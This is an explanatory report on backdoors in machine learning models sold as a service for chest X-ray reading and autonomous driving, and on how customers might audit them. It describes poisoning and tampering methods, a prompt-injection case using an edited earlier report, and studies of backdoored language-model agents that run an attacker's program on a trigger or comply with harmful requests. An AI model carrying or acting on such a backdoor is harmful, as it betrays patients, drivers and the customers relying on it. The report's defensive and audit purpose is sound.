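# Backdoor Risk in Third-Party Models Supplied as a Service to Healthcare and Autonomous Driving

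## What buying a model as a service involves, and what a backdoor is

In Model-as-a-Service (MaaS), one company, the provider, hosts a trained machine learning model and answers other companies' queries through an interface. The provider may not have trained the model itself. The customer, here a hospital, medical device maker or vehicle maker, sends inputs such as X-ray images or camera frames and uses the outputs in its own work or product. In the most common arrangement, the customer never has a copy of the model.

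A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model that makes it produce an output the attacker chose when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger, and leaves its ordinary outputs unchanged. A chest X-ray model with a backdoor might report clear lungs on any film that bears a certain mark. A road-sign model might read a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign has a yellow sticker on it. Both models perform as advertised on all other inputs, which makes the backdoor hard for the customer to notice.

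Cost is one reason for hospitals to buy models this way. Microsoft's *Health and Life Sciences AI Frontiers* describes CxrReportGen Premium, a model that drafts chest X-ray reports at a planned price of $2.18 per 1,000 images, or about $2,180 for a million. Renting the two graphics processors needed to run the open version costs about $64,000 a year at list price, however few images the hospital sends. These are the seller's own figures, but at a million images a year the service would be much cheaper even if they were somewhat inaccurate. The product entered private preview in June 2026. Microsoft states that it is not a medical device and that a clinician must review every draft.

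### One chest X-ray, from the hospital to the answer

*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 studies of the security of such services. It divides a service into five layers and identifies five trust boundaries, where data, software or claims pass between organisations that cannot simply rely on one another. The review covers only language models. Its scheme fits CxrReportGen Premium well, since that product contains a language model, but needs some adapting for a plain image classifier that returns a probability.

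The request begins in the hospital's own application, in the layer that Zhou and colleagues call context assembly. After a radiographer takes an X-ray, the application decides what to send with it, such as the reason for the examination, the technique, a comparison study and earlier reports. The hospital or its software vendor controls this step. The assembled material contains a trust boundary because the application's instructions, the user's input and outside text, like an earlier report from another clinic, deserve different degrees of trust. A language model receives all of it as one sequence, and nothing in current models enforces these differences. With an image-only classifier this boundary largely disappears, though the image itself may still come from elsewhere.

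The hospital then has to send the film off-site. Microsoft's Precision Imaging Network (PIN), a separate platform that carries imaging studies to models from several companies, shows how this works. According to Microsoft's *Accelerator Gateway*, a small service on the hospital's premises receives the study, encrypts and compresses it, sends it over a connection that accepts no inbound traffic, and tracks its status until the result is ready. These steps protect the film in transit but do not affect what the model does with it.

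The provider controls the interface layer at the other end. This layer checks who is calling, applies limits, returns the answer and counts usage for billing. An outside caller can learn about the model only through this layer, and the provider decides whether it returns a label alone, a label with a probability, or a full report.

The inference runtime sits behind the interface and consists of the serving software and the machines that run it. Microsoft's *PIN Cloud‑based AI services* explains that a request to PIN enters a managed queue, where a worker container (a sealed software package) picks it up and runs a partner company's model. The partner builds the container and Microsoft operates the servers, so one company makes the model and another hosts it. Customers of a large service also share its runtime, and because one customer's requests can affect another's, Zhou and colleagues draw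 a boundary between customers.

Weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behaviour. They come from the model supply and customisation layer, where most of the work took place long before the hospital sent its film. For CxrReportGen Premium, Microsoft trained on about 160,000 chest X-ray exams from 67,000 patients. It started from an image encoder named BiomedCLIP and a language model named Phi-3-Mini, each with its own training history. A hospital can adapt the result to its own reporting style with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, and leaves the base model unchanged. Control over the adapter is split because the hospital chooses the films, but the training runs on the provider's machines and the weights cannot leave Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft also advertises "regularly refreshed training", so the weights behind a given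 address may change during a contract.

The supply-chain boundary separates the provider from its suppliers of data, base models, adapters and software libraries. Zhou and colleagues place backdoors at this boundary. Attackers in the supply chain appear in only five of the 120 studies they reviewed, and none of the 50 defences they examined addresses such an attacker. These counts suggest that researchers studying language-model services have paid little attention to the supply chain, although the review only sampled the literature on model misbehaviour and left out image classifiers.

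The answer returns to the output layer. PIN delivers a structured report to the radiologist's reporting software or worklist, and the radiologist corrects and signs it. In the whole exchange, the customer has sent the film to the provider and received an answer and a claim about which model produced it. Zhou and colleagues observe that most researchers who study models assume an honest provider and so do not examine this boundary between customer and provider.

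Microsoft makes the customer solely responsible for any clinical use, including verifying outputs. However, the hospital controls only the application at the start and the use of the report at the end. A backdoor would sit in the layers between, which the hospital does not control.

### Four forms of deployment, and what the customer can see in each

The same five layers can belong to different parties. Zhou and colleagues distinguish four forms of deployment, and the choice among them largely determines what a customer can inspect.

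| Form | Who runs the model | What the customer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The provider | Outputs, response times, the bill, and any documents the provider chooses to publish |
| Private deployment | The customer, or a provider whose environment the customer may audit | The serving environment, often the weights, seldom all of the training data |
| Reseller or other intermediary | The intermediary, or a company behind it | Outputs, and the intermediary's statement of which model it uses |
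| Edge or decentralised | Several parties, each running a part | The part on the customer's own hardware, and the outputs of the rest |

CxrReportGen Premium is a public interface in this sense. The older, open-weight CxrReportGen can be used privately. Microsoft's documentation says customers can deploy it on their own computing capacity and query it there. The hospital then has the weights but takes on the upkeep, and the model's catalogue entry, Microsoft's *CxrReportGen*, makes the user responsible for verifying outputs, as the paid service does. Private hosting does not always give the customer access to the weights. Zhou and colleagues describe hardware protection that keeps a provider's weights secret even on a machine the customer controls.

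PIN is an intermediary. Imaging Technology News (2025) reported in November 2025 that Qure.ai, a company that applies AI to routine chest X-rays, was integrating its products into the platform. A hospital that buys through such a platform can reach many tools through one connection, and it depends on at least two companies for each answer. Without extra mechanisms, an intermediary's customers generally cannot verify which model is answering, and a dishonest intermediary could secretly substitute another. The edge form matters most for vehicles. A car might run part of a perception model on board and the rest on a supplier's server. The vehicle maker could then examine the first part but only query the second.

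Auditors have names for these degrees of visibility. Black-box access is the ability to query a model and see its outputs, without seeing its weights, code or training data. White-box access is the ability to inspect the weights and architecture. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) also includes the ability to observe the model's internal signals and train it further. Grey-box access falls between the two, for example when the interface also reveals some internal values. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how the developer built the model, such as documentation, source code, training data and internal test results. A hospital with the weights of the open X-ray model has white-box access but may still know very little about the films used to train it.

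### What a backdoor does to a model

Information security traditionally protects three properties, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines for federal agencies in *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*. Confidentiality means keeping information from people without authority to see it, and it fails if a stranger reads the patient's film at the provider's data centre. Availability means timely and reliable access to information, and it fails if no report comes back. Integrity means guarding information against improper modification or destruction, and includes its authenticity. It fails if someone has arranged for the report to call a collapsed lung normal, even if the report arrives promptly and privately.

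NIST (2025) describes an integrity violation in machine learning as deliberate interference that makes a system perform against its intended objectives and produce the predictions an adversary wants. Backdoors are integrity violations. Much of a hospital's security questionnaire covers encryption, access control and uptime guarantees, which protect confidentiality and availability. All of these can work properly even when the model contains a backdoor.

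Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Backdoors*, give the standard definition. Let F be a clean model, G the backdoored one, T an operation that adds the trigger to an input, and R the output that the attacker has chosen. Then:

- G(x) = F(x) for every input x without the trigger
- G(T(x)) = R for every input x to which T has added the trigger

The trigger can be an object in the picture, a shape with a particular texture, or a filter over the whole image, as long as G responds to it and the attacker can produce it. It should also be rare in normal use, as NIST points out, since otherwise the model's errors would accumulate and make its users suspicious. For example, if the trigger were a mark that appeared on every film from one ward, the radiologists would soon notice the errors and contact the vendor.

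Real backdoored models satisfy the two equations only approximately, so researchers report two rates. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the output the attacker chose. A backdoor is a concern only when both rates are high. For example, a model that calls every film clear has an attack success rate of 100% for the output "clear", but nobody would buy it because it misses every abnormal film.

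Backdoors do not fit neatly into the terms used for service contracts. Zhou and colleagues classify them under behavioural integrity, the goal that a model follows the provider's policy and respects the ranking of instructions from developer and user. This works when an outsider has corrupted the provider's supplies, but less well when the provider planted the backdoor, a possibility that Li and colleagues raise explicitly, because the model is then doing what its provider intends. Service integrity, the property that the model answering queries is the one the customer contracted for, does not rule out backdoors either, because an honest provider will still deliver any backdoor that the contracted model had from the start.

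### Why the validation report looks the same

Suppose a hospital wants to buy a classifier that sorts chest X-rays into "disease" and "clear". Before signing, it tests the service on 2,000 of its own X-rays, half of them from patients with disease. The figures below are invented, but a clean accuracy of 95% and an attack success rate of 99% are plausible for this kind of model. The attacker's chosen output is "clear".

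| | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| All validation films classified correctly | 1,900 of 2,000 (95%) | 1,900 of 2,000 (95%) |
| Diseased films flagged | 940 of 1,000 | 940 of 1,000 |
| Healthy films cleared | 960 of 1,000 | 960 of 1,000 |
| Diseased films with the trigger, called clear | about 60 of 1,000 | 990 of 1,000 |

The first three rows make up the validation report. The hospital cannot produce the fourth row, because that requires films with the trigger on them, and only whoever planted the backdoor knows the trigger. The clean model also misses about 6% of diseased films, so the backdoor raises the miss rate on films with the trigger from about 6% to 99%. In practice, two separately trained models would disagree on some films, but this does not help the hospital because it has no clean version of the model to compare with.

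A larger or more careful report of the same type would do little to reveal the backdoor. Results broken down by age, sex or scanner are still averages over films without the trigger. A few stray triggers in the test set would not reveal it either. Each diseased film with the mark would lower the backdoored model's number of correct answers by about 0.93 on average, because the model finds 94% of diseased films without the mark and 1% of those with it. With 2,000 films, chance alone moves the number of correct answers by about ten in either direction (one standard error). The test would need about twenty marked films of diseased patients for overall accuracy to fall by two standard errors, and even then the hospital would see a slightly weaker model and have no particular reason to suspect sabotage. An auditor who looked at the errors one by one might spot the mark they shared, if it was visible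 and the auditor was looking for one.

How much this should worry a customer depends on what else queries can reveal, and two groups of researchers emphasize different points. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should have black-box access at the very least. They consider answers from the live system more conclusive evidence about it than other forms of access provide. Queries also do not expose trade secrets, and they let the auditor try cases that have not yet occurred. The same test works on any model and is cheap enough to repeat, so a hospital could rerun its 2,000 films after every update. Casper and colleagues argue that there are far too many possible inputs for anyone to understand a model from queries alone. Auditors have to guess which inputs are relevant, and black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding failures that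 ordinary test sets miss, including backdoors.

Cen and Alur disagree with Casper and colleagues less than their papers' titles suggest. Cen and Alur concede that query access is not sufficient in every context and that it cannot show what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice. Casper and colleagues have the stronger argument on backdoors, at least for ordinary test sets, because each answer is solid evidence of how the model reads the film the hospital sent, but the trigger is on a film it did not send. An auditor can also alter inputs systematically, search for patterns that change the answer, or watch how confidence shifts where the interface reveals it. These methods may detect some backdoors, but cryptographers have proved, under stated assumptions, that no efficient test by queries can detect others.

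## How a backdoor differs from other hidden faults

Suppose an auditor testing a chest X-ray service discovers a small grey patch that makes the service call almost every diseased film clear. The patch works like a trigger, but this does not prove that somebody planted a backdoor. Other faults can also pass ordinary validation and later change a model's answers, and they call for different remedies. The table compares them with a backdoor.

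| Fault | Did someone plant it? | Does it need a secret? | Who can activate it? | Would ordinary testing show it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Yes | Yes, the trigger | Whoever knows the trigger | No |
| Adversarial example | No | No | Anyone who can work out the right alteration | No |
| Failure on one patient group | Usually not | No | Any patient in the group, without meaning to | Yes, if the tester breaks the results down by that group |
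| Malicious code in a model file | Yes | No | Whoever loads the file, without knowing it | No, but a scan of the file might |
| Instruction hidden in a document | Yes, in the input | No | Anyone whose text reaches the model | Only if the test includes such documents |
| Owner's watermark | Yes, the owner did | Yes, a set of special inputs | The owner, or anyone who learns the inputs | No |
| Undisclosed business rule | Yes, the provider did | Usually not | The provider, or any customer who happens to meet the condition | Only if the test meets the condition |

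### Faults outside the weights

Malicious files, hidden instructions and business rules can all exist alongside perfectly sound weights.

People usually share models as files, and some file formats can hold program code as well as numbers. Pickle, the format in which the PyTorch library usually saves models, can run any code as soon as someone opens the file. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Models Are Codes*, scanned 705,991 models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them, and found 91 malicious ones, or about one in 7,800. Of these, 76 used pickle or a close relative, and 15 used a feature of the Keras library that lets a model include custom functions. One of the 91 opened a connection that let an outsider run commands on the user's computer.

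Such code runs when the file loads and needs no trigger, and the model's predictions may be faultless. With a served model, the provider loads the file, so the attack affects the provider's machines and possibly the patients' images on them. The provider can scan its files or accept only formats such as Safetensors, which store only numbers. Neither precaution helps against a backdoor, because it is in the numbers. Zhou and colleagues put both attacks under one type of adversary, the supply-chain attacker. That is reasonable for a hospital deciding which suppliers to trust, but a clean file scan does not show how the model behaves. The 91 files also do not indicate how common backdoors are, since Zhao and colleagues were looking for harmful code.

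Prompt injection hides an instruction in the model's input. For example, if a hospital sends earlier reports with a chest X-ray, someone who can edit one of those reports could add a sentence telling the model to describe the lungs as clear. A language model might follow that instruction because it does not separate instructions from data. The attacker needs no secret, so an auditor can test the service with similar instructions.

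A backdoor's trigger can also be text, but the text need not mean anything relevant. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) is the final account of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme whose evaluators built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. One of their triggers was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer". An auditor could hardly guess this phrase, and it should have no special effect on a clean model.

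Business rules are harder to classify. A provider might program its servers to send films to a cheaper model at busy hours without telling the hospital. The rule is ordinary server software, so inspecting either model's weights would not reveal it. It is not a backdoor, because nobody can use it to choose the answer for a particular film.

However, a commercial scheme can also be a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical company that trains a loan classifier for a bank and then secretly sells applicants a "profile-cleaning" service. The service tells them which digits of their application to change so that the bank's model approves the loan. The TrojAI evaluators built a milder version, a language model that answered the user's question correctly and then, if the question contained the trigger,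 advertised a fictional product. Some of the advertisements it produced were not in its training data. A customer who sees only outputs could not tell whether such a scheme was in the weights or in the surrounding software.

### Watermarks and weak spots

A company that fears theft can train its model to give odd, prearranged answers to a few secret inputs. If a rival's service later gives the same answers, the company has evidence that the rival copied the model. This kind of watermark fits the usual definition of a backdoor, with the secret inputs as triggers. It is acceptable if the secret inputs are ones that no patient would produce, such as a drawing in place of a film, but the hospital cannot check this without seeing the inputs. If the watermark were a mark that worked on any film, anyone who learned it could alter diagnoses, whatever the owner intended.

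A model that misses more disease in one group of patients usually owes the fault to its training data. Reese and colleagues propose a way to measure such weak spots. They keep the true class y fixed and compare error rates with and without some attribute:

- difference = P(error | attribute present, true class y) − P(error | attribute absent, true class y)

The evaluators tried this on a model that classifies satellite images. Its error rate on images of military facilities taken between 8 and 9 a.m. differed from its rate at other hours by about 14 standard errors. The evaluators picked the most extreme of many time windows, and the hour may correlate with place or season, so the result does not establish that the time of day caused the errors. A hospital could make the same comparison by scanner, ward or age group using only queries and its own records.

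The comparison would not reveal a cause, though. An attacker could use membership of a patient group as the trigger, and the error rates might then look just like those of a model trained on too few patients from that group.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often very slightly, so that an untampered model misreads it. It is the fault in the table most easily confused with a backdoor. Reese and colleagues report that false alarms were a problem throughout TrojAI. If a patch on an image changes the model's answer, the cause may be a backdoor or an adversarial example, and some apparent backdoors were errors of a badly trained model.

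Goldwasser and colleagues draw four distinctions between natural adversarial examples and the backdoors they construct. One is the source of the weakness. Even if a training method guaranteed a model free of adversarial examples, a malicious trainer could deliver a model that looked the same but misread a slightly altered version of any input. Another is who can exploit the weakness. Anyone can potentially exploit a natural adversarial example, but exploiting a backdoor requires a key that only the trainer and the trainer's associates have.

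Supervising the training does not necessarily prevent a backdoor either. A trainer could prove that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and still plant a backdoor by tampering with the random numbers the algorithm uses.

The last difference is how much the input must be changed. For an input of d numbers, a natural adversarial example requires a change of roughly √d, while a planted one requires only about d^ε, where ε can be any small positive number. A greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 50,176, so √d is 224 and d^ε, with ε = 1/4, is about 15. These figures only illustrate the gap, because the formulas describe how the change grows with the size of the input and leave out constants.

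These distinctions apply to mathematical constructions, but not always to cruder backdoors. Anyone who sees a yellow sticker make a car misread a stop sign can copy the sticker. One of Goldwasser and colleagues' designs has the same weakness. Its key is a fixed pattern added to the input, so anyone who compares a single film before and after the change can extract the pattern and use it on other films. Their other design requires a new digital signature for each altered input, and seeing old signatures, however many, does not help an outsider make a new one.

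### Backdoors that nobody planted

Many adversarial examples work on only one image, while a trigger works on nearly all images. This difference is not enough to identify a planted backdoor, because normally trained models have triggers too, as Tao, Cheng and colleagues found in *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Annual Computer Security Applications Conference, 2024). A 2022 preprint, *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, had already described such "natural backdoors".

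The researchers downloaded 54 models from sources they trusted, 40 for images and 14 for text. They used known backdoor attacks as templates for what a trigger might look like. For each template, an optimisation program adjusted the pattern until as many inputs as possible received a chosen wrong answer. The pattern could be no larger than the one in the planted version of the attack. For most image triggers, the search needed access to the model itself and between 100 and 300 images. The search produced 315 working triggers, at least one for every model.

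In one case, a patch covering 0.9% of the image made a standard image classifier assign 93.8% of 50,000 test images to the same wrong class. A comparable planted trigger covered 4.6% of the image. The single word "tomatoes" made a text classifier misjudge 90% of film reviews. The next table gives average success rates for 20 clean models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes.

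| Alteration | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Mixing in half of a picture from another class | 99.95% |
| Faint change across the whole picture | 95.5% |
| Small patch in a fixed place | 88.3% |
| Patch whose pattern and place vary with the picture | 83.6% |
| Colour filter | 68.0% |
| Slight warping | 31.5% |

These averages somewhat overstate the attacker's success because they use each model's best result among several target classes. The top row means little, since there is some reason to classify a picture that is half aeroplane as "aeroplane". Warping mostly failed. The researchers altered image files, not physical objects, and none of the models was for medicine or driving. Even so, the patch results are hard to dismiss, because the lowest success rate among the 20 models was 76%.

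Tao and colleagues attribute the triggers mainly to the training data. They trained three models on different random 80% samples of the same data, and a trigger made for one worked on the others 81% to 96% of the time. An outsider who cannot obtain a served model's weights might therefore train a substitute on similar data, find a trigger in it and try that trigger on the service, although the study did not test this on a commercial product.

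Reese and colleagues, the TrojAI evaluators, are more confident that planted triggers stand out. They optimised patches against traffic-sign classifiers, some clean and some with backdoors. Some of the strongest patches in effect reproduced a planted trigger. No other small patch on a sign succeeded more than 80% of the time, whereas planted triggers almost always worked. They concluded that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack.

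Differences in set-up partly explain the disagreement. TrojAI's classifiers had extra training to resist adversarial changes, and its patches had to survive simulated rain and fog. Tao and colleagues also tested some models with mild training of this sort, and patches still succeeded more than 70% of the time. Stronger training defeated small patches but lowered the model's ordinary accuracy from 75.8% to 56.1%. A success rate near 100% is therefore some evidence that a backdoor was planted, but no rate is proof, since the patch that succeeded 93.8% of the time came from a clean model.

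The auditor's grey patch shows that someone could make the X-ray service fail, but not that anyone deliberately planted the weakness, because the auditor's own search may have created the patch. When Tao and colleagues ran three existing backdoor scanners on their clean models, the scanners found 24, 53 and 65 working triggers. An investigator who treated those triggers as proof of sabotage would have wrongly accused the models' developers.

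To establish a crime, the investigator would need evidence of how the trigger got into the model, such as altered films in the training data, records of who changed the labels, or a signature check in the network that serves no medical purpose. The investigator could also try the patch on other companies' models. If it works on those too, the likely cause is shared training data, though someone may have poisoned that data.

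### Intent or behaviour

Tao and colleagues define a backdoor entirely by behaviour. The model must have high accuracy on clean inputs, and a single alteration must have a high attack success rate while still letting a person read the input correctly. It does not matter who caused the weakness, just as a flaw in ordinary software is a security hole whether a saboteur or a careless programmer left it. A definition by intent also requires that someone put the behaviour there deliberately. Goldwasser and colleagues build intent into their mathematical definition, in which a backdoor consists of one procedure that produces the model together with a key and a second that uses the key.

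People who study malicious files must also choose whether to classify them by intent or by behaviour. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) examines how many models on Hugging Face are "deliberately malicious", but counts a model as malicious if it performs dangerous operations such as running system commands. Zhao and colleagues reviewed suspicious code by hand and judged some of it to be harmless demonstrations by researchers. They also found models labelled "for research use" that connected to outside servers when loaded.

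A criminal court trying someone for sabotage needs to define a backdoor by intent. A working trigger would be one piece of evidence among several, and the defence could point to the 315 triggers that nobody planted.

Behaviour is a better criterion than intent for a regulator deciding whether a product may stay in use. Proving intent could take years, and patients would be at risk in the meantime. Intent matters later, when the regulator sets penalties or decides whether to examine the supplier's other products. A purely behavioural rule could also cover watermarks, so the regulator would have to require owners to disclose them and show that they cannot affect real cases.

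A safety engineer should also judge faults by behaviour, but has to ask whether somebody can choose when the failure happens. An accidental weakness that depends on a rare scanner setting causes errors about as often as that setting occurs. If an attacker can produce the trigger at will, the failures may come at the worst moment or in many vehicles at once, and past error rates can't be used to estimate the risk. This is also true of inherent backdoors.

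Whether a backdoor was planted or is inherent still affects how it can be repaired. Tao and colleagues found that several methods for removing planted backdoors had little effect on inherent ones. Retraining one model on triggers generated during the retraining worked better, reducing the success rate of patches from 95% to 27% and lowering accuracy by two percentage points. Retraining requires access to the weights, so a hospital that can only query the model would have to ask the provider to do it.

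## How a backdoor gets into a served model, and how likely that is

Many people work on a chest X-ray model before a hospital sends it a film. Any of them could plant a backdoor while collecting the training data, building a component that the model reuses, training the model, adapting it to one customer, or preparing a later update. In most of these cases, the provider can be a victim too.

| Route | Who must be dishonest, or suffer a breach | The provider's position |
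|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Anyone who can add to the data or alter it | Victim |
| Pretrained component | The component's developer, or whoever distributes it | Victim |
| Main training | The company that trains the model, or one of its employees | Culprit if it trained the model and meant to do it, otherwise victim |
| Customer-specific adapter | Whoever prepares the customer's examples, or whoever runs the training | Unwitting helper in the first case, culprit or victim in the second |
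| Later update | Anyone in the rows above, or someone who can release a new version | Culprit or victim |

### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means inserting or altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves. An attacker who wanted an X-ray model to miss disease might add a mark to some diseased films in the training data and relabel them "clear". That takes access to the films, which an employee of a contributing hospital, a labelling contractor or an intruder might have. Poisoning text from the web is easier, because anyone can publish a page that a developer may later collect.

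Earlier studies assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large language model would be an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, counting repeats, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into that text. Each poisoned document began normally, then contained the trigger (a short made-up tag) and ended in random fragments of words.

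The attack succeeded if a model wrote gibberish after the tag and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured this by perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted a rise of 50 as visible damage. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was more than 200 by the end of training for models of every size. The attack failed with 100 documents. About the same number of poisoned documents was enough for the largest and smallest models, even though the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

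This result is limited evidence about models that read X-rays or drive cars. The models in the study handled only text, and none of them made diagnoses or controlled vehicles. Producing gibberish is also simple to learn and easy to notice. A radiologist would immediately spot a report full of random words, but a false "clear" looks like any other. Anthropic, in its own account of the study, leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. The figure of 250 does not carry over to medical images either. Among the 160,000 exams that Microsoft used for CxrReportGen Premium, 250 would be about 0.16%, a thousand times the share in the largest language model's training data, and the study provides no basis for judging whether 250 exams would be too few or more than enough.

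In an October 2026 follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues tried a more harmful behaviour. They trained three language models on 100 billion tokens (word fragments), 0.1% of them poisoned, then turned each model into an agent, a program that carries out tasks by issuing commands on the user's computer. The agent was meant to download and run a program from the attacker's server when the trigger appeared. One trigger was a rare string of symbols, and the other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear in a user's request without the attacker doing anything.

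| Model size (weights) | Success with the file path | Success with the rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

In these rates, a request counts as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts, so a single attempt would succeed less often. Without the trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and they did as well as unpoisoned models on ordinary tests.

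The attack used roughly 500,000 documents, far more than the one in the 2025 study. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents, which contained about as much text as the 250 longer ones used by Souly and colleagues. The largest model then issued the command on only 1.4% of requests. That figure comes from a single training run with the rare string, and they did not test the file path with so few documents. A few hundred documents can teach a model to write gibberish, but nobody has shown that this number can reliably teach it a harmful action. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly says that the 2025 study makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could plant a complex behaviour in a leading model.

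An attacker might still be able to poison the larger amount. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues (2023) that someone could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of one widely used training dataset. This matters to a hospital mainly when its X-ray product contains a general language model.

### A pretrained component from a third party

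Developers often start from a network that someone else has trained on everyday photographs. They keep its feature extractor f, which turns an image x into a list of numbers, and add a classifier g, which turns those numbers into a diagnosis. The system's output is g(f(x)). If someone has tampered with f, the diagnosis can be wrong even if the developer made no mistakes in building g.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tried this on a skin-cancer system and a steering system in *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems*. Their "triggers" were individual images chosen in advance, along with slightly noisy copies, with no added mark. The researchers altered some of the weights in f so that its output for the chosen image was similar to its output for an image from the class they wanted. An attacker could use this against a particular patient whose photograph they already had, but not against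 any patient who came to the clinic. The researchers made the noisy copies by computer, so it is unclear whether the attack would work on a new photograph of the same mole.

The skin-cancer system used a standard network, Inception.v3, which the researchers adapted with most of a set of 3,239 skin images in three disease categories. With the genuine component, the system was right 77.2% of the time. With tampered components, it gave the attacker's diagnosis for 98 of 100 chosen images, each targeted separately, and its overall accuracy changed by only 0.3 percentage points. The simulated attacker knew neither the classifier nor the images used for adaptation. With other classifier designs, the attack succeeded 80% to 99% of the time. When one component targeted ten images, all ten received the wrong diagnosis in 90% of trials.

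The steering system combined pictures from three cameras to predict the angle of the steering wheel. Its mean squared error was normally 0.018, but rose to 0.22, about 12 times as large, on scenes with a chosen picture from the centre camera. In a version with three tampered components, chosen pictures from all three cameras raised the error to 0.67. The researchers used recordings of a human driver, so they measured errors in the predicted angle, not how a car would have moved. A moving car takes many pictures a second, so one bad prediction might make little difference.

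### How one supplier's fault reaches many customers

Ji and colleagues also found that, of 16,167 machine learning projects active in 2016 on the code-sharing site GitHub, 2,220 used at least one of five popular pretrained networks. VGG, the most popular, appeared in 931. If someone had tampered with the copy of VGG that most people downloaded, hundreds of projects could have inherited the fault.

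Selling models as a service concentrates the risk further. Suppose a provider builds one X-ray model on a tampered component and sells it to forty hospitals. Each hospital tests the service on its own films and gets good results. None of these films contain the trigger, so forty good results reveal little more than one would about whether the model has a backdoor, even though they may look like independent confirmation.

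How widely a backdoor in a shared component can do harm depends on its trigger. A backdoor triggered by one patient's photograph has no effect at hospitals that patient never visits, but if the trigger is a sticker that any camera can see, every vehicle with the component is at risk. Sharing one provider's model does make repair easier, because a provider that learns of the backdoor can replace the model for all its customers at once.

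### Training, customisation and updates

A dishonest trainer can insert a backdoor directly because it controls the data, the labels and the code. It may have a commercial motive, like the company in Goldwasser and colleagues' loan example. The provider is the culprit if its managers ordered the backdoor, but a victim if an employee planted it secretly or an intruder got into the training system, though customers may reasonably ask why nobody noticed. On a platform such as Microsoft's PIN, the host may know little about how its partner companies trained their models.

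Zhou and colleagues list the typical aims of a dishonest provider as reading customers' data, substituting models and misreporting usage, but do not include backdoors. Leaving them out is plausible for a provider's management, because a company that depends on repeat business has little to gain from sabotaging its own product, but that reasoning applies less to an employee who has taken a bribe.

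Training an adapter takes far fewer examples than the main training, and the customer supplies those examples. An employee or contractor who prepares a hospital's examples could therefore plant a backdoor without seeing the weights. Souly and colleagues tested something similar on language models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned (trained further on new examples) through the company's public interface. Their trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Here too, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. For an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly weakened the attack. The researchers add that nobody has closely studied how practical it would be to infiltrate the contractors who supply such data.

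On this route, the provider runs the training as requested and may never learn that it has produced a backdoored model. The damage usually affects only one customer, unless others use the same adapter. The hospital has the unusual advantage of owning the training examples, so it can inspect them itself.

Every update can introduce a backdoor by the routes already described. Ji and colleagues identify system maintenance as one of two main ways a tampered component enters a system. Component developers release new versions trained on more data, and system builders are tempted to install them without examining them because readjusting the whole system takes work. An intruder in the provider's release system could also publish a tampered version directly. A hospital that validated the service before the update would then be relying on a report about the earlier version, which had no backdoor.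 Providers can also replace a model without announcing it, which makes it hard for customers to know when to test again.

### Whether backdoors survive fine-tuning

A provider that buys a component usually trains it further, and a hospital may then fine-tune the result on its own radiology images. Such training on clean data sometimes suppresses a backdoor, but often does not.

In the skin-cancer experiment, Ji and colleagues kept fine-tuning for up to 500 passes over the images, and the attack success rate settled at about 96%. In a similar test on speech recognition, fine-tuning tended to undo changes to the last layer of the feature extractor, while changes to a middle layer lasted. Souly and colleagues taught a language model to switch from English to German at a trigger, then continued training it on clean text. The backdoor weakened slowly, and its rate of decline varied with how they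 had mixed in the poisoned text. They compared only three cases and did not claim to know why the rate varied.

Hu and colleagues put their models through three further stages of clean training. The models learned first from example conversations and tasks, then from pairs of better and worse answers (preference training), and finally by trial and error on tasks that a program could check. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the backdoor's success rates after these stages were 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7%. Before the first stage, the backdoor had rarely appeared because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. Even a tester who knew the trigger could have thought the model nearly harmless at that point.

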